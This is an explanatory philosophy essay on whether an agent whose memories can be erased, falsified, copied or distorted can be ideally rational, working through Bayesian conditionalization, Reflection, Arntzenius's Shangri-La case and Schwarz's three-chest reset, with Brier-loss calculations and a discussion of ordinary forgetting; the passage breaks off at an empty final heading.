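# Can an agent be perfectly rational when its memory can be erased, falsified or copied?

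## What does perfect rationality demand over time?

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, often imagine a perfectly rational agent who meets every requirement of rational belief. Most formal accounts assume that this agent retains what she learns. Real people forget, and philosophers have imagined more extreme cases, such as a drug that erases a memory, an implant that supplies a false one, a machine that copies a person, and a potion that impairs reasoning but leaves memory intact. Some conclude that no agent exposed to such things could be perfectly rational. Evaluating that conclusion requires a few concepts, mostly from Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree.

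### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true).

Some requirements concern how credences fit together at a single moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives the example of someone who, before a die is rolled, believes more strongly that it will land on six than that it will land on an even number. These beliefs don't fit together, since every way of rolling a six is a way of rolling an even number. The general requirement, Probabilism, is that credences obey the laws of probability. No credence is negative, the credences in a complete set of rival possibilities add up to 1, and the credence in a claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it holds.

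Conditionalization governs change. Let Cr₁ stand for your credences before you learn something and Cr₂ for your credences afterwards. If E is everything you learn in between, and you did not start out with credence 0 in E, then for any hypothesis H:

Cr₂(H) = Cr₁(H | E) = Cr₁(H and E) / Cr₁(E)

In words, your new credence in H is your old credence in H given E. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, motivates this rule with the idea that learning should reflect past suppositions. If you think rain is 80% likely on the supposition that the barometer falls, you should think rain is 80% likely when you see the barometer fall.

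For example, a patient named Ruth is about to be tested for an infection. Her credence that she has it is 0.10. She knows that the test comes back positive for 90% of infected people and 20% of healthy people. The table shows how a positive result affects the four possibilities she faces.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, test positive | 0.09 | 0.33 |
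| Infected, test negative | 0.01 | 0 |
| Healthy, test positive | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Healthy, test negative | 0.72 | 0 |

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology* divides the procedure into two steps. The agent first sets to zero her credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence, then multiplies her remaining credences by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. Here the two remaining credences add up to 0.27, so Ruth divides each by 0.27, and her credence that she is infected rises from 0.10 to one third. The two credences keep their old ratio of 1 to 2, which seems right because both possibilities include a positive result, so the result alone cannot favor one over the other.

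Conditionalization can never raise a credence of 0. Suppose you are certain of A, so that your credence in not-A is 0. Then your credence in "not-A and E" is also 0, whatever E may be, and dividing 0 by Cr₁(E) still gives 0, so you stay certain of A. Carr infers in *Don't Stop Believing* that once you have rationally learned something, you can never rationally unlearn it, and concedes that this is a strong and controversial constraint. Ruth is now certain that her result was positive. If a year later she has forgotten the result and thinks it only 27% likely that it was positive, she cannot have reached that credence by conditionalizing on any evidence.

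Perhaps nobody should be completely certain of a test result. Richard Jeffrey's more flexible version of the rule allows for this by letting an experience raise your credence in E to a number below 1. But the change must still come from experience, and a lapse of memory is not an experience.

### Norms at a time and norms across times

You can find the die-roller's mistake by looking at her beliefs at a single time. To find Ruth's, you also have to know what she believed a year ago, because a credence of 0.27 in a positive result is reasonable for someone who has never seen the result. Probabilism is a "synchronic" norm, meaning that it applies to beliefs at one time. A dynamic, or "diachronic", norm governs how beliefs at one time relate to beliefs at another.

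Carr gives the extreme example of an agent whose beliefs all change at random every minute. At each instant, her credences obey the laws of probability and fit her current experience. She believes she comes from Orlando, a minute later from Paris, and a minute after that from Guelph. She breaks no norm on beliefs at a single time, but Carr thinks she still falls short of ideal rationality. Defenders of the time-slice view must disagree, because they hold that an agent's rationality at a given time depends only on her mental state at that time.

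Conditionalization looks like the model case of a dynamic norm, but one can also read it as a norm on plans. This version requires only that any plan you now have for responding to evidence E be a plan to conditionalize on E. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the major arguments for conditionalization support this version, not the one about what you actually do later. The difference matters here because Ruth could have a faultless plan at noon, lose a memory to somebody's drug at one o'clock, and fail to carry the plan out.

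The dynamic version itself has more than one form. In *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Meacham distinguishes an interval rule, which links your credences at any two times through all the evidence you received between them, from a sequential rule, which applies each time you receive new evidence. Ruth's forgetting clearly breaks the interval rule. It is harder to show that it breaks the sequential rule, because she received no new evidence when she forgot. Carr's broader norm, that an agent should change her beliefs only by updating on new evidence, does rule out Ruth's forgetting.

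### Reflection

Bas van Fraassen proposed a further principle in 1984. Reflection ties what you think now to what you expect to think later:

Cr₁(A | Cr₂(A) = x) = x

On the supposition that tomorrow your credence in A will be 0.7, your credence in A today should be 0.7. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, puts the idea more loosely: you should treat your future self as an expert, and your present credence should equal the credence you expect to have. (Reflection is itself a norm on beliefs at one time. It concerns your opinions today, some of which happen to be about tomorrow.)

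Ruth satisfies it on the eve of her test. She has credence 0.27 that the result will be positive, which would raise her credence in the hypothesis being tested to one third, and credence 0.73 that the result will be negative, which would lower that credence to about 0.014. The weighted average is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, which is her present credence. If she is certain that she will conditionalize on whatever the test shows, her present credence has to equal the weighted average of the credences she might end up with.

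The intuitive argument for the principle assumes that you will lose no information overnight and that only evidence will change your beliefs. If both hold, you will know tomorrow everything you know today and more. If you could already tell that the extra evidence would leave you with a credence of 0.7 in a claim, it would be perverse to keep your credence at 0.4 until then. The critics' counterexamples are cases where one of the two assumptions fails.

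### The ideal agent and her evidence

An ideally rational agent is a reasoner without cognitive limits who meets every requirement of rational belief. Her credences are precise and always coherent, and she sees every logical consequence of what she believes. She is certain at once that 2,147,483,647 is prime, while a human would need a computer or a long calculation. No real person meets this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such idealizations to the physicist's frictionless plane, which is useful because it leaves things out. Carr observes that Bayesians tend to equate being rational with being ideally rational, and readily accept that none of us qualifies. So calling an agent less than perfectly rational need not imply blame.

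Evidentialism is the view that your credence should match the support given by the evidence you have now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* discusses it under Alvin Goldman's name for it, "evidential proportionalism". While Ruth remembers her result, evidentialism and conditionalization both require a credence of one third. If, once she has forgotten it, she has only the base rate of the infection to go on, evidentialism requires her to return to 0.10, while the interval form of conditionalization still requires one third. This conflict depends on what counts as the evidence she has now. A defender of dynamic norms can insist, as Carr does, that an agent's evidence is everything she has ever received, including what she can no longer access. Ruth's credence should then still be one third.

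A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when you are, rather than about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) begins with a story of John Perry's, who once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped to deal with the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". In another of Perry's examples, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library reads his own biography and a detailed description of the library, and still does not know who or where he is.

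Beliefs of this kind also limit the result about certainties. A rational agent can be certain on Monday that today is Monday, but should no longer be certain of that on Tuesday, and this change is not a failure of memory. The rule that certainties last makes sense for claims whose truth does not depend on who is thinking them or when.

Brier loss measures how inaccurate a credence is. It is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If Ruth is infected, a credence of 0.10 has a loss of (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81, and a credence of one third has a loss of 0.44. If she is healthy, the losses are 0.01 and 0.11, so a false positive makes her less accurate than she was. She still has reason to want the test, because by her credences before the test, her expected loss is 0.09 if she ignores the result and about 0.07 if she conditionalizes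 on it.

The squaring matters because plain distances can favour absurd credences. Suppose exactly one of three claims is true and you have no idea which. A credence of one third in each seems sensible, and a credence of 0 in each seems absurd. But if you add up the plain distances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the absurd credences do better whichever claim is true, with a total of 1 against 4/3. If you add up the squares instead, the sensible credences do better, with 2/3 against 1.

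### Four ways to interfere with a mind

It is tempting to lump the strange cases together as "memory tampering", but they damage different things.

Memory erasure removes a memory and puts nothing in its place. Ruth can no longer say how her test came out, so the two rows of the table that the result had ruled out are possible again, as far as she knows. Her remaining beliefs may be entirely coherent, and she may well notice the gap in her memory.

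When a memory is replaced, there is no gap to notice. Suppose somebody replaces Ruth's memory of the positive result with a clear memory of a negative one that feels genuine. If she trusts it, she rules out a set of rows that includes the true one, then reaches the wrong answer without making any mistake in her reasoning from there.

Duplication can make Ruth doubt her past without changing her memory. Suppose a machine builds a second person whose experiences and apparent memories are, from the inside, indistinguishable from Ruth's. Ruth still has all her information about the test, but if she knows about the machine, she now has to ask which of the two she is. Her uncertainty about this self-locating question can then spread to other beliefs. She can doubt even "I took a test", because the duplicate never took one.

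Distortion damages an agent's reasoning but leaves the evidence intact. Ruth remembers the positive result and the test's error rates, but a drug makes her treat them as good news, and her credence that she has the infection drops to 0.02. The stock example is Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would derange him. Van Fraassen (1995) reports that most of the examples used to criticize Reflection resembled the Ulysses story. Unlike a clean erasure, distortion can leave faults that are visible in the agent's beliefs at a single moment. Carr mentions a drug that makes a person believe contradictions, and argues that we should view that person and someone with scrambled memories the same way, as doing the best they can in circumstances that others have forced on them, but not as ideally rational.

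The disagreement is about that comparison. Freedom from cognitive limits concerns an agent's own powers, and it does not obviously include protection from other people's drugs and machines. Being open to interference is also a much weaker condition than suffering it, since an agent might be open to all four kinds and never suffer any of them. Can an agent who is open to such interference still meet the ideal?

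## Why would a memory wipe make perfect rationality impossible?

The case for thinking that exposure to tampering rules out perfect rationality has four premises.

1. A perfectly rational agent keeps what she has learned, and gives it up only when new evidence tells against it.
2. Tampering can make two different histories end in the same mental state, even though the agent learned different things in them.
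3. An agent's credences depend on her mental state, so histories that end in the same state end in the same credences.
4. A perfectly rational agent has dispositions that would lead her to meet every requirement, whichever of those histories she had lived through.

Suppose an agent learns in one possible history that a claim is true and in another that it is false, and a memory wipe leaves her in the same state in both. Her credence in the claim is then the same in both histories, so she has lost what she learned in at least one of them. Nobody exposed to this kind of tampering can therefore have the dispositions that perfect rationality requires.

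This argument combines the work of several authors. Carr defends the first premise, as does Schwarz (2025) in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, where he holds that ideal agents never forget. The second premise comes from a story that Arntzenius (2003) told for a different purpose in *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection*. Schwarz (2025) supports the third in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, pointing out that if an agent's cognitive system is insensitive to the difference between two situations, she cannot be disposed to form different beliefs in them. The fourth is a way of reading norms that Schwarz calls "architectural". Schwarz comes closest to accepting all four premises, while Arntzenius rejects the first.

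### Two roads to Shangri-La

Arntzenius imagines a traveler bound for Shangri-La, where the law admits only people who will not know, once inside, which road they took. To satisfy the law, the guardians will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, he will take the Path by the Mountains and his memory will be left unaltered. If it lands tails, he will take the Path by the Sea, and as he enters Shangri-La the guardians will replace his memory of the sea with a memory of a journey through the mountains. He has agreed to this plan and knows all of it in advance.

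Suppose the coin lands heads. The traveler's credence in heads is 1/2 before the toss and 1 on the road, where he can see the mountains. Arntzenius argues that it should return to 1/2 when he arrives. The traveler knows that he would remember the mountains whichever road he had taken, so his memories are not evidence about how the coin landed, and he can rely only on the fact that it was fair.

The guardians did nothing to this traveler, so his memories of the mountains are genuine. But he can't rely on them, because he knows what the guardians would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

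His change of mind violates conditionalization, which can never lower a credence of 1. It also violates Reflection. On the road, he can foresee that his credence in heads will soon be 1/2, so Reflection requires him to have that credence already, and to doubt that he is in the mountains while looking at them.

Arntzenius notes that the same problem arises if there is an unreliable memory-swapping device at the end of each road. Suppose travelers by the mountains have a 10% chance of ending up with sea memories, and travelers by the sea have an 80% chance of ending up with mountain memories. Someone who arrives with mountain memories should then have a credence of 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53, in heads, and someone with sea memories should have a credence of one third. The memories are now weak evidence about the coin toss, but a traveler who was certain on the road still has to give up his certainty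 at the gate.

Arntzenius thinks that a fully rational person would do exactly what the traveler does, and that conditionalization and Reflection are therefore not general requirements of rationality. The impossibility argument starts from the same story but keeps the requirement, which implies that the traveler is not perfectly rational.

### What the merger costs

Schwarz considers only dispositions that an agent could actually have, and compares them by their expected accuracy. Brier loss makes this comparison easy for Shangri-La.

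Let x be the traveler's credence in heads after he arrives. If both roads lead to the same mental state, x must be the same number on both. His loss is (1 − x)² if the coin landed heads and x² if it landed tails. Before the toss these outcomes are equally likely, so his expected loss is:

½(1 − x)² + ½x² = (x − ½)² + ¼

The best he can do is choose x = ½, which makes the squared term zero and leaves an expected loss of 1/4. An agent who remembered her journey would have a credence of 1 after heads and 0 after tails, so her loss would be 0 either way. A traveler who always arrives certain that he came by the mountains has a loss of 0 on one road and 1 on the other, so his expected loss is 1/2, twice that of the undecided traveler.

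If the chance of going by the mountains is p instead of 1/2, the best single credence is p and the expected loss is p(1 − p). When p is 0.99, the loss is about 0.01, so a remote risk of tampering reduces accuracy very little. But any drop from certainty, even to 0.99, violates the requirement to keep what you learned.

This calculation is open to challenge because it takes the expectation from before the toss. A traveler already on the mountain road is certain of heads, so he expects a loss of 0 if he stays certain and 1/4 if he drops to 1/2. It is unclear why he should defer to an expectation he no longer holds. Schwarz answers with what he calls an "anti-luck" condition, which says that the norms of rationality do not depend on features of the environment that could easily have been different, such as the result of a coin toss. If they did, they could require someone to be certain that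 an unseen coin had landed heads, just because it had.

The method is more contentious when the same state can recur within one history, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a sleeper may wake twice without remembering the first time. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that Schwarz's treatment of that problem fails. The Shangri-La case avoids this complication because each road has only one arrival.

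### Does the traveler have to become undecided?

Arntzenius reports an objection that van Fraassen made in conversation. Van Fraassen accepts that the traveler should violate conditionalization, but not that he should violate Reflection. Van Fraassen suggests that the traveler's credence in heads should become completely vague on arrival, covering the whole range from 0 to 1.

Vagueness helps under van Fraassen's looser version of Reflection, which requires only that your present opinion lie within the range spanned by the opinions you might come to have. *Sleeping Beauty and the Forgetful Bayesian* applies this version to foreseen forgetting. If you expect your future opinion to span everything from 0 to 1, any present credence meets the requirement, including the traveler's certainty on the mountain road.

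Arntzenius replies with an example of two travelers in a car. One never looks out of the window, so his credence in heads stays at 1/2, and the memory device does not affect him. His companion looks out. When they arrive, they seem to be in the same position, since each knows only that somebody tossed a fair coin. Yet on van Fraassen's proposal the first traveler has a precise credence of 1/2 and his companion has no definite opinion at all, merely because he looked out. The objection seems right to me because the two travelers have the same information to go on, but van Fraassen could say that having once known the answer is a relevant difference.

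Whichever of them is right, vagueness does not save the first premise of the impossibility argument, because a traveler with a vague credence has lost what he learned on the road, just as a traveler with a credence of 1/2 has.

Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, objects more to Arntzenius's reasoning than to his verdict. Arntzenius assumes that the traveler's evidence consists of how things now seem to the traveler, but Weatherson thinks that memory preserves evidence. If you learned a fact years ago and still remember it, the fact itself is your evidence, and you don't have to infer it from the feeling of remembering.

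To show what is puzzling about Shangri-La, Weatherson gives the traveler, Hugh, a hidden camera in his glasses. A friend, Laurie, watches the mountain journey on a distant screen. The guardians don't alter Laurie's memory, and they leave Hugh's alone because he went by the mountains. That night, it seems rational for Laurie to be sure which way Hugh went, but not for Hugh. One explanation is that their evidence consists of their present apparent memories, and only Laurie's are trustworthy. Weatherson's explanation is that memory stops passing on evidence when you have good reason to distrust it, as Hugh does because of the guardians. He admits that he can't yet explain why a reason for distrust should have this effect on a faculty that only preserves evidence.

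Weatherson then changes the story so that travelers choose between Vegemite and Marmite before they set out. Sati chooses Vegemite, which she has always preferred, and goes by the mountains. Anyone who chooses Marmite faces the coin toss, and those who lose it, including Joe, go by the sea and receive false memories of the mountains, of having chosen Vegemite and of always having liked it better. Joe's situation seems to him just as Sati's seems to her, but Weatherson thinks that Sati knows which way she came and that Joe should not be confident. Hugh would have had false memories if one coin toss had gone differently, whereas Sati would also have needed a different upbringing, which she remembers not having.

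Schwarz's 2008 post *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* challenges the figure of 1/2 most directly. He distinguishes the principle that your beliefs should fit the evidence you have now from the weaker principle that they should fit the evidence you have now or had earlier. Only the first requires the traveler to return to 1/2. On the road, the traveler was certain of heads and knew exactly what he would experience on arrival. Schwarz thinks it is at least not irrational for him to stay certain, since he learns nothing unexpected at the gate.

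Schwarz supports this with two robots that collect tennis balls. A "Conservative" robot stores the location of a basket until it encounters evidence that the location is wrong. A "Cartesian" robot wipes its store at every instant and refills it with whatever its sensors detect, so it loses the basket as soon as it turns to pick up a ball. The Conservative robot is clearly more useful. But a reader commented under the post that the contents of the robot's store might count as present evidence, in which case the example would not separate the two principles. The example also leaves out the guardians. Keeping stored information is a good policy when nobody else can write to the store, but the guardians can. If they overwrote the store of every Conservative robot that came by the sea, all these robots would arrive certain that they had come by the mountains, with the expected loss of 1/2 calculated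 above.

### Three chests and a midnight reset

Schwarz devised a case to show that treating genuine memories as evidence, but not false ones, causes problems. That view might otherwise have let the traveler by the mountains keep his certainty.

On Monday you face a red, a green and a blue chest. One of them contains a treasure, and your credence is one third for each. The experimenter opens the red chest on Monday and the green chest on Tuesday, and you see what is inside. If the chest is empty, nothing more happens. If you see the treasure, then at midnight the experimenter puts you into the state you would have been in if the chest had been empty. You know all this. On Wednesday you will seem to remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure is.

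Suppose that your credences on Wednesday should fit your genuine memories. The table shows what they should then be.

| Where the treasure is | What you genuinely remember | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red chest | An empty green chest | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Green chest | An empty red chest | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blue chest | Two empty chests | 0 | 0 | about 1 |

Your credence in Blue rises from one third in every row. You can work this out before the first chest opens, so you know you will soon think Blue more likely, wherever the treasure is. Schwarz points out that you could exploit this. If you were worried about a lump in your neck, you could ask the experimenter to put the treasure in the blue chest if and only if the lump is benign, and expect to be reassured by Wednesday.

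This may not refute Weatherson. On his view, your memory stops providing evidence when you have reason to distrust it, and being told about the midnight resets seems an excellent reason. If so, none of your apparent memories of the chests counts as evidence, and your probability for each returns to one third. The case is still a problem for the simpler view that genuine memories always count.

### Norms as building instructions

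If you saw the treasure in the red chest, keeping what you learned would mean being confident on Wednesday that it was there. The only way Schwarz finds to do this is strange. You would need a fixed disposition to become certain on Monday night that the treasure is in the red chest, no matter what you saw. The experimenter would put you into the state you would have been in if the red chest had been empty, but in that state you would also have been certain that it held the treasure. The reset would therefore leave your true belief unchanged.

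You need to have had this disposition all along. If you acquired it only on seeing the treasure, the reset would remove it, because the reset puts you into the state you would have been in had the red chest been empty. The disposition helps only if the treasure is in the red chest, since a dogmatist about Red who sees the treasure in the green chest will still end up certain of Red.

The lucky dogmatist meets the requirement if it concerns only what she actually does. Some philosophers accept a similar view of perception, on which you should believe that a wall is red if it is red, but not if it is a white wall under red light, even though you cannot tell the two apart. Schwarz suspects that we feel uneasy about such verdicts because we naturally read epistemic norms as partial instructions for building an ideal agent. On this architectural reading, conditionalization requires a general disposition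 that would make your new credence equal your old conditional credence whatever you learned. The dogmatist lacks this disposition, even though her credences happen to match in this case.

Schwarz accepts the architectural reading for dynamic norms and considers two designs for an agent who faces the chests. The first keeps its beliefs unless somebody overwrites them. On Wednesday it is certain that the treasure is in Blue, wherever it really is, and its mistakes might be excused because the experimenter planted the false belief. Schwarz prefers the second design, which allows for the threat of overwriting. Because the agent's Wednesday beliefs cannot depend on what it saw, it should update as if it had seen nothing and have a credence of one third in each chest.

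The Brier losses bear him out. Here the loss is the sum over all three chests, and "about 1" counts as 1.

| Credences on Wednesday | Loss if Red | Loss if Green | Loss if Blue | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything you saw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow genuine memories only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| One third each | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Certain of Red | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Certain of Blue | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4/3 |

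Only the last three rows describe agents you could build, because the first two require an agent to have different credences while in identical states. Of these three, indifference is the best. The agent who trusts her memory unless somebody overwrites it does no better than the dogmatist about Red.

The second row shows that following genuine memories would improve your expected accuracy compared with the credences you started with, from a loss of 2/3 to 1/3. Schwarz counts a foreseeable fall in accuracy among the faults of this approach, which is correct in comparison with an agent who keeps everything she saw. The stronger objection is that nobody could do it, because an agent whose credences differed between the red case and the blue case could notice the difference and work out where the treasure was.

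Schwarz's own answer also has an unwelcome consequence. It implies that if the treasure is in the blue chest, you should end up knowing no more than you did at the start, even though you see two empty chests and nobody tampers with you.

### How thorough does the tampering have to be?

The second premise requires that the two histories end in the same state, and many kinds of tampering don't produce this result. In Shangri-La, erasing only the memory of the sea journey would not be enough, because a traveler who arrived with no memory of his journey could infer that he had come by sea. The guardians have to replace the memory or erase it on both routes.

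Even replacing an agent's memories may not be enough to make perfect rationality impossible. In a note on the chests, Schwarz considers an experimenter who merely implants vivid experiences of having found the red chest empty. An agent who knows in advance that she will have those experiences whatever she saw can dismiss them and keep her belief that the treasure is in the red chest. The same seems to apply to a traveler by the sea if the guardians change what he seems to remember but not his certainty about the coin. He would have clear memories of the mountains but firmly believe that he never went there.

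An implanted belief is harder to resist. Schwarz thinks you might still recover the truth if some trace of what you saw survived in your state after the implant. Suppose you are disposed to become undecided about whether the treasure is in the red chest if and only if you see it there. When you wake up, you can examine your credence, and if you are undecided, you can infer that the treasure is in the red chest.

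Schwarz builds a full reset into his story because it leaves no trace. He calls it memory erasure, but it replaces everything about you that depends on what you saw, not only your memories. Mental preparation can't get around it, because whatever you prepared in response to seeing the treasure disappears too.

The reset also has to cover anything the agent can consult. Hugh could telephone Laurie, and you could write "red" on a slip of paper on Monday evening. Real people guard against forgetting in these ways. So the second premise holds only when the tampering is complete and the agent has no outside record she can trust. Most of the drugs and implants that philosophers imagine are less thorough.

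### Three senses of "impossible"

Even when the second premise holds, it is easy to conclude too much, because "she cannot be perfectly rational" can mean different things.

The argument shows that in at least one of her possible histories, the agent fails to keep what she learned. It does not show that she will in fact fail, because she may not be living through that history. For example, a traveler by the mountains who stays certain of his route has kept everything he learned, and so has the dogmatist about Red if the treasure is in the red chest.

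It might mean that no disposition would lead her to comply in all the circumstances she might face. The four premises support this reading, but its importance depends on which circumstances count. If every conceivable history counts, the argument proves too much. Somebody could conceivably overwrite the beliefs of any agent who has a brain, so we would all fall short of the ideal even if nobody had built a memory machine. Schwarz's anti-luck condition suggests counting only circumstances that could easily have been actual. On this version Hugh falls short, because the coin in Shangri-La could easily have landed tails. Sati may not fall short, because she could not easily have grown up preferring Marmite.

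But the narrower range has the odd consequence that a machine never used on an agent can keep her from being perfectly rational. Suppose Sati's neighbor builds a reset machine and tosses a coin to decide whether to use it on her. The toss comes out against using it, and she never hears about it. On the architectural reading, she could not have been perfectly rational that day, although her beliefs, reasoning and memory were exactly what they would have been without the machine. A defender of the argument can accept this, since dispositions can depend on surroundings. But perfect rationality then looks less like something the agent achieves and more like a fact about her surroundings.

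Finally, "impossible" might mean that the agent cannot know that she is complying with the norm. Suppose a traveler went by the mountains and remains certain that he did. If the guardians perform full resets, he would be equally certain after a journey by the sea, so he cannot tell whether he kept his certainty, as the norm requires, or received it from them.

Schwarz remarks that an agent's uncertainty about whether she is ideal seems to make her non-ideal, because it leads her to depart from the ideal norms. But he later says that it would be odd for ideal rationality to require an agent to know contingent facts about her present and future cognitive abilities, and that agents without such knowledge may still be ideally rational "in any reasonable sense". If this later view is right, conditionalization is the best rule for agents who know they can always follow it, and breaking it does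 not by itself show that an agent is less than ideal.

### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Requiring the traveler to keep what he learned may seem unfair if the guardians can make that impossible. Philosophers often hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that you are never required to do what you cannot do. If that is true here, the first premise does not apply to people exposed to full resets. They can be perfectly rational by doing the best they can, which in Shangri-La means arriving with a credence of 1/2.

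How strong this objection is depends on what "can" means. When the treasure is in the red chest, it is possible to end up confident in Red, since the dogmatist does. But we would not normally say that someone can open a safe just because she might happen to dial the right numbers. The objection needs the stronger principle that you are required to do only what you could do reliably.

Schwarz suggests that we can accept this without giving up the ideal, because what someone ought to do is always relative to the circumstances we hold fixed. If we ignore the reset, you ought to remain confident in Red after seeing the treasure there, but if we hold the reset fixed, you ought to have a credence of one third in each chest. These claims are compatible, just as we ought to check our proofs twice even though an ideal agent would have no need to work through one.

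Weatherson argues that someone can be in a situation where every option is irrational. His example is Ned, who has foolishly decided to buy a wooden bed and is now driving to the store. Buying the bed would be irrational, but so would reconsidering his decision without new evidence. Weatherson doesn't find this unfair, because Ned's own mistake put him in that situation. That defense doesn't apply to the traveler, who made no mistake and is in difficulty only because of what the guardians might have done.

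The objection has some force, but its defenders have to explain why it does not also excuse ordinary forgetting, which people cannot help either. If doing the best you can within your limits were enough for perfect rationality, a forgetful person who managed her forgetfulness as well as she could would be perfectly rational, and the term would no longer describe a reasoner without cognitive limits. To avoid this, defenders of the objection have to treat limits that the guardians impose differently from limits in the agent's own powers.

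## Is forgetting irrational or only unfortunate?

The impossibility argument starts from the premise that a perfectly rational agent keeps what she has learned until she gets new evidence against it. Ordinary forgetting tests that premise better than a memory machine does, because nobody else interferes with her memory.

### What counts as forgetting?

Philosophers have described forgetting as the loss of a stored record, the loss of a belief, or a failure to recall something. Frise (2018), in *Forgetting*, finds loss too narrow a definition and failure to recall too broad, since at any moment you aren't recalling most of what you know. On his account, you forget something if you learned it earlier, you fail to recall it, and you either meant to recall it or couldn't have. If you plan to phone a friend at noon but are too absorbed in your work to think of it, you have forgotten, even though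 an alarm would have reminded you.

On this account, you can forget something you still know. In a trivia game, for example, you may know that the fifth US president was James Monroe but have his name stuck on the tip of your tongue.

Such a player has not given up any information, so the premise does not apply to her. It does apply to Ruth, the patient with the positive test, if she no longer believes that her result was positive. A mixed case is also possible, in which she keeps her credence of one third that she is infected but no longer knows what it is based on.

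### Why excuse it?

In *Don’t forget forgetting*, Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2019) quote two philosophers who think that forgetting is not a failure of rationality. Timothy Williamson wrote in 2000 that "forgetting is not irrational; it is just unfortunate". Sarah Moss remarked in 2015 that it would be strange to call someone irrational for forgetting last night's dinner.

Singer and colleagues argue that a lack of direct control doesn't exempt forgetting from being irrational, because it would exempt beliefs too, and beliefs can plainly be irrational. You can't decide to believe that grass is purple any more than you can decide to forget that it is green. But you can influence both belief and memory indirectly, for instance by spending time with religious believers until you share their faith, or by repeating a fact until you remember it.

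Carr adds in *Don't Stop Believing* that a norm against forgetting is in one respect less demanding than other ideals. No human could believe every logical consequence of her beliefs, but someone who forgets already had the required beliefs and only had to keep them.

Defenders of the time-slice view give a different reason, which is that you can't consult your old credences if you no longer have access to them. Even if you could, they see no reason to defer to your own past opinions over those of other people you consider equally reliable. Schwarz thinks this misunderstands dynamic norms, which constrain how a belief state develops rather than advise you to look up your old credences and revise them. The old state matters because the development starts there, whether or not you can look it up.

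### Two apples in a box

Schwarz supports the premise with an everyday example. You watch someone put two apples into an empty box and then take one out, and you have no reason to suspect a trick. You should think that one apple is left, but to work that out you must still have the information that two went in.

A time-slice theorist can say that what you should believe depends on whether you remember the two apples in the box, and that rationality doesn't determine whether you do. Schwarz disagrees. He thinks something has gone wrong if you believe the box contains five apples or none, or if you say you don't know.

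These mistakes don't support him equally. If you have forgotten how many apples went in, you have no grounds for believing that there are five, so that answer is already irrational under evidentialism. Professing ignorance is the better test, because your present evidence may support exactly that. A reasoner without cognitive limits surely wouldn't lose count of two apples, but a time-slice theorist can call losing count a failure of memory, not of rationality.

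Schwarz compares forgetting to working on a mathematical problem. Ideal agents do neither, because they already know the answer to every solvable problem and never lose information. Humans have to calculate, and since their storage is limited, they may do well to keep only what they are likely to need. Forgetting can therefore be rational for humans even though an ideal agent would never forget.

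### Throwing evidence away

Carr argues that people who drop all norms across time to excuse forgetting end up excusing much more. Suppose a man has strong opinions about whether capital punishment deters crime. He learns of a study that counts against them and should become less confident, but he involuntarily discards the evidence. He soon has no beliefs about the study, and he goes on endorsing his old opinions without worry.

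This is a textbook case of irrationality, even though his beliefs may be coherent and fit his evidence at every moment. You can find his mistake only by comparing different times. Carr points out that cognitive biases produce irrational beliefs even though they are involuntary, which answers the objection that he is irrational only if he discards the study on purpose.

The example strongly supports some norm across time, but it less clearly supports a norm against every loss of information. The man seems irrational because he loses exactly the evidence he would rather not have. Under a norm against biased loss, he would be irrational, but someone who forgets last night's dinner would not. Carr leaves room for a weaker norm of this kind, suggesting that conditionalization might apply only between episodes of forgetting, if psychology can distinguish forgetting from discarding.

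### Is it ever better to lose information?

Gilbert Harman defended forgetting in 1986 on the ground that it keeps the mind free of clutter. As Dogramaci recounts the argument in *Forget and Forgive*, you form beliefs every day from a large amount of evidence. Storing everything you would need to justify each belief would be hugely wasteful, so it is better to keep the belief and forget the evidence.

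Harman's advice to avoid clutter is sensible for anyone with a limited memory. An agent with unlimited storage and instant access to it has no clutter to avoid, so Harman can be right about humans while Schwarz is right about ideal agents.

Carr discusses a harder case, adapted from David Christensen, in which even an agent with a perfect memory might benefit from giving up information. A coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, with a 3/4 chance of landing heads if it is biased. You learn how it landed, and a colleague learns whether it is biased. Nobody is allowed to know both, but a device can replace your credences with your colleague's.

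Suppose you learn that the coin landed heads. Your credence that it is biased rises to 0.6, and your expected Brier loss, summed over the two questions, is 0.24. If you use the device, you will know whether the coin is biased, but your credence in heads will drop to 1/2 or 3/4. Your expected loss is then about 0.14, so you expect the exchange to make you more accurate. After tails you should refuse, because the exchange would raise your expected loss from 0.22 to 0.35.

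Carr sees two responses. You can keep conditionalization and call the exchange rational only for practical purposes, or you can loosen the norm to allow losses that bring larger gains. But the exchange is attractive only because the agent isn't allowed to know both answers. So you can restrict the premise to pure losses, where the agent gets no information in return, and it still covers memory wipes.

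### Keeping the belief and losing the evidence

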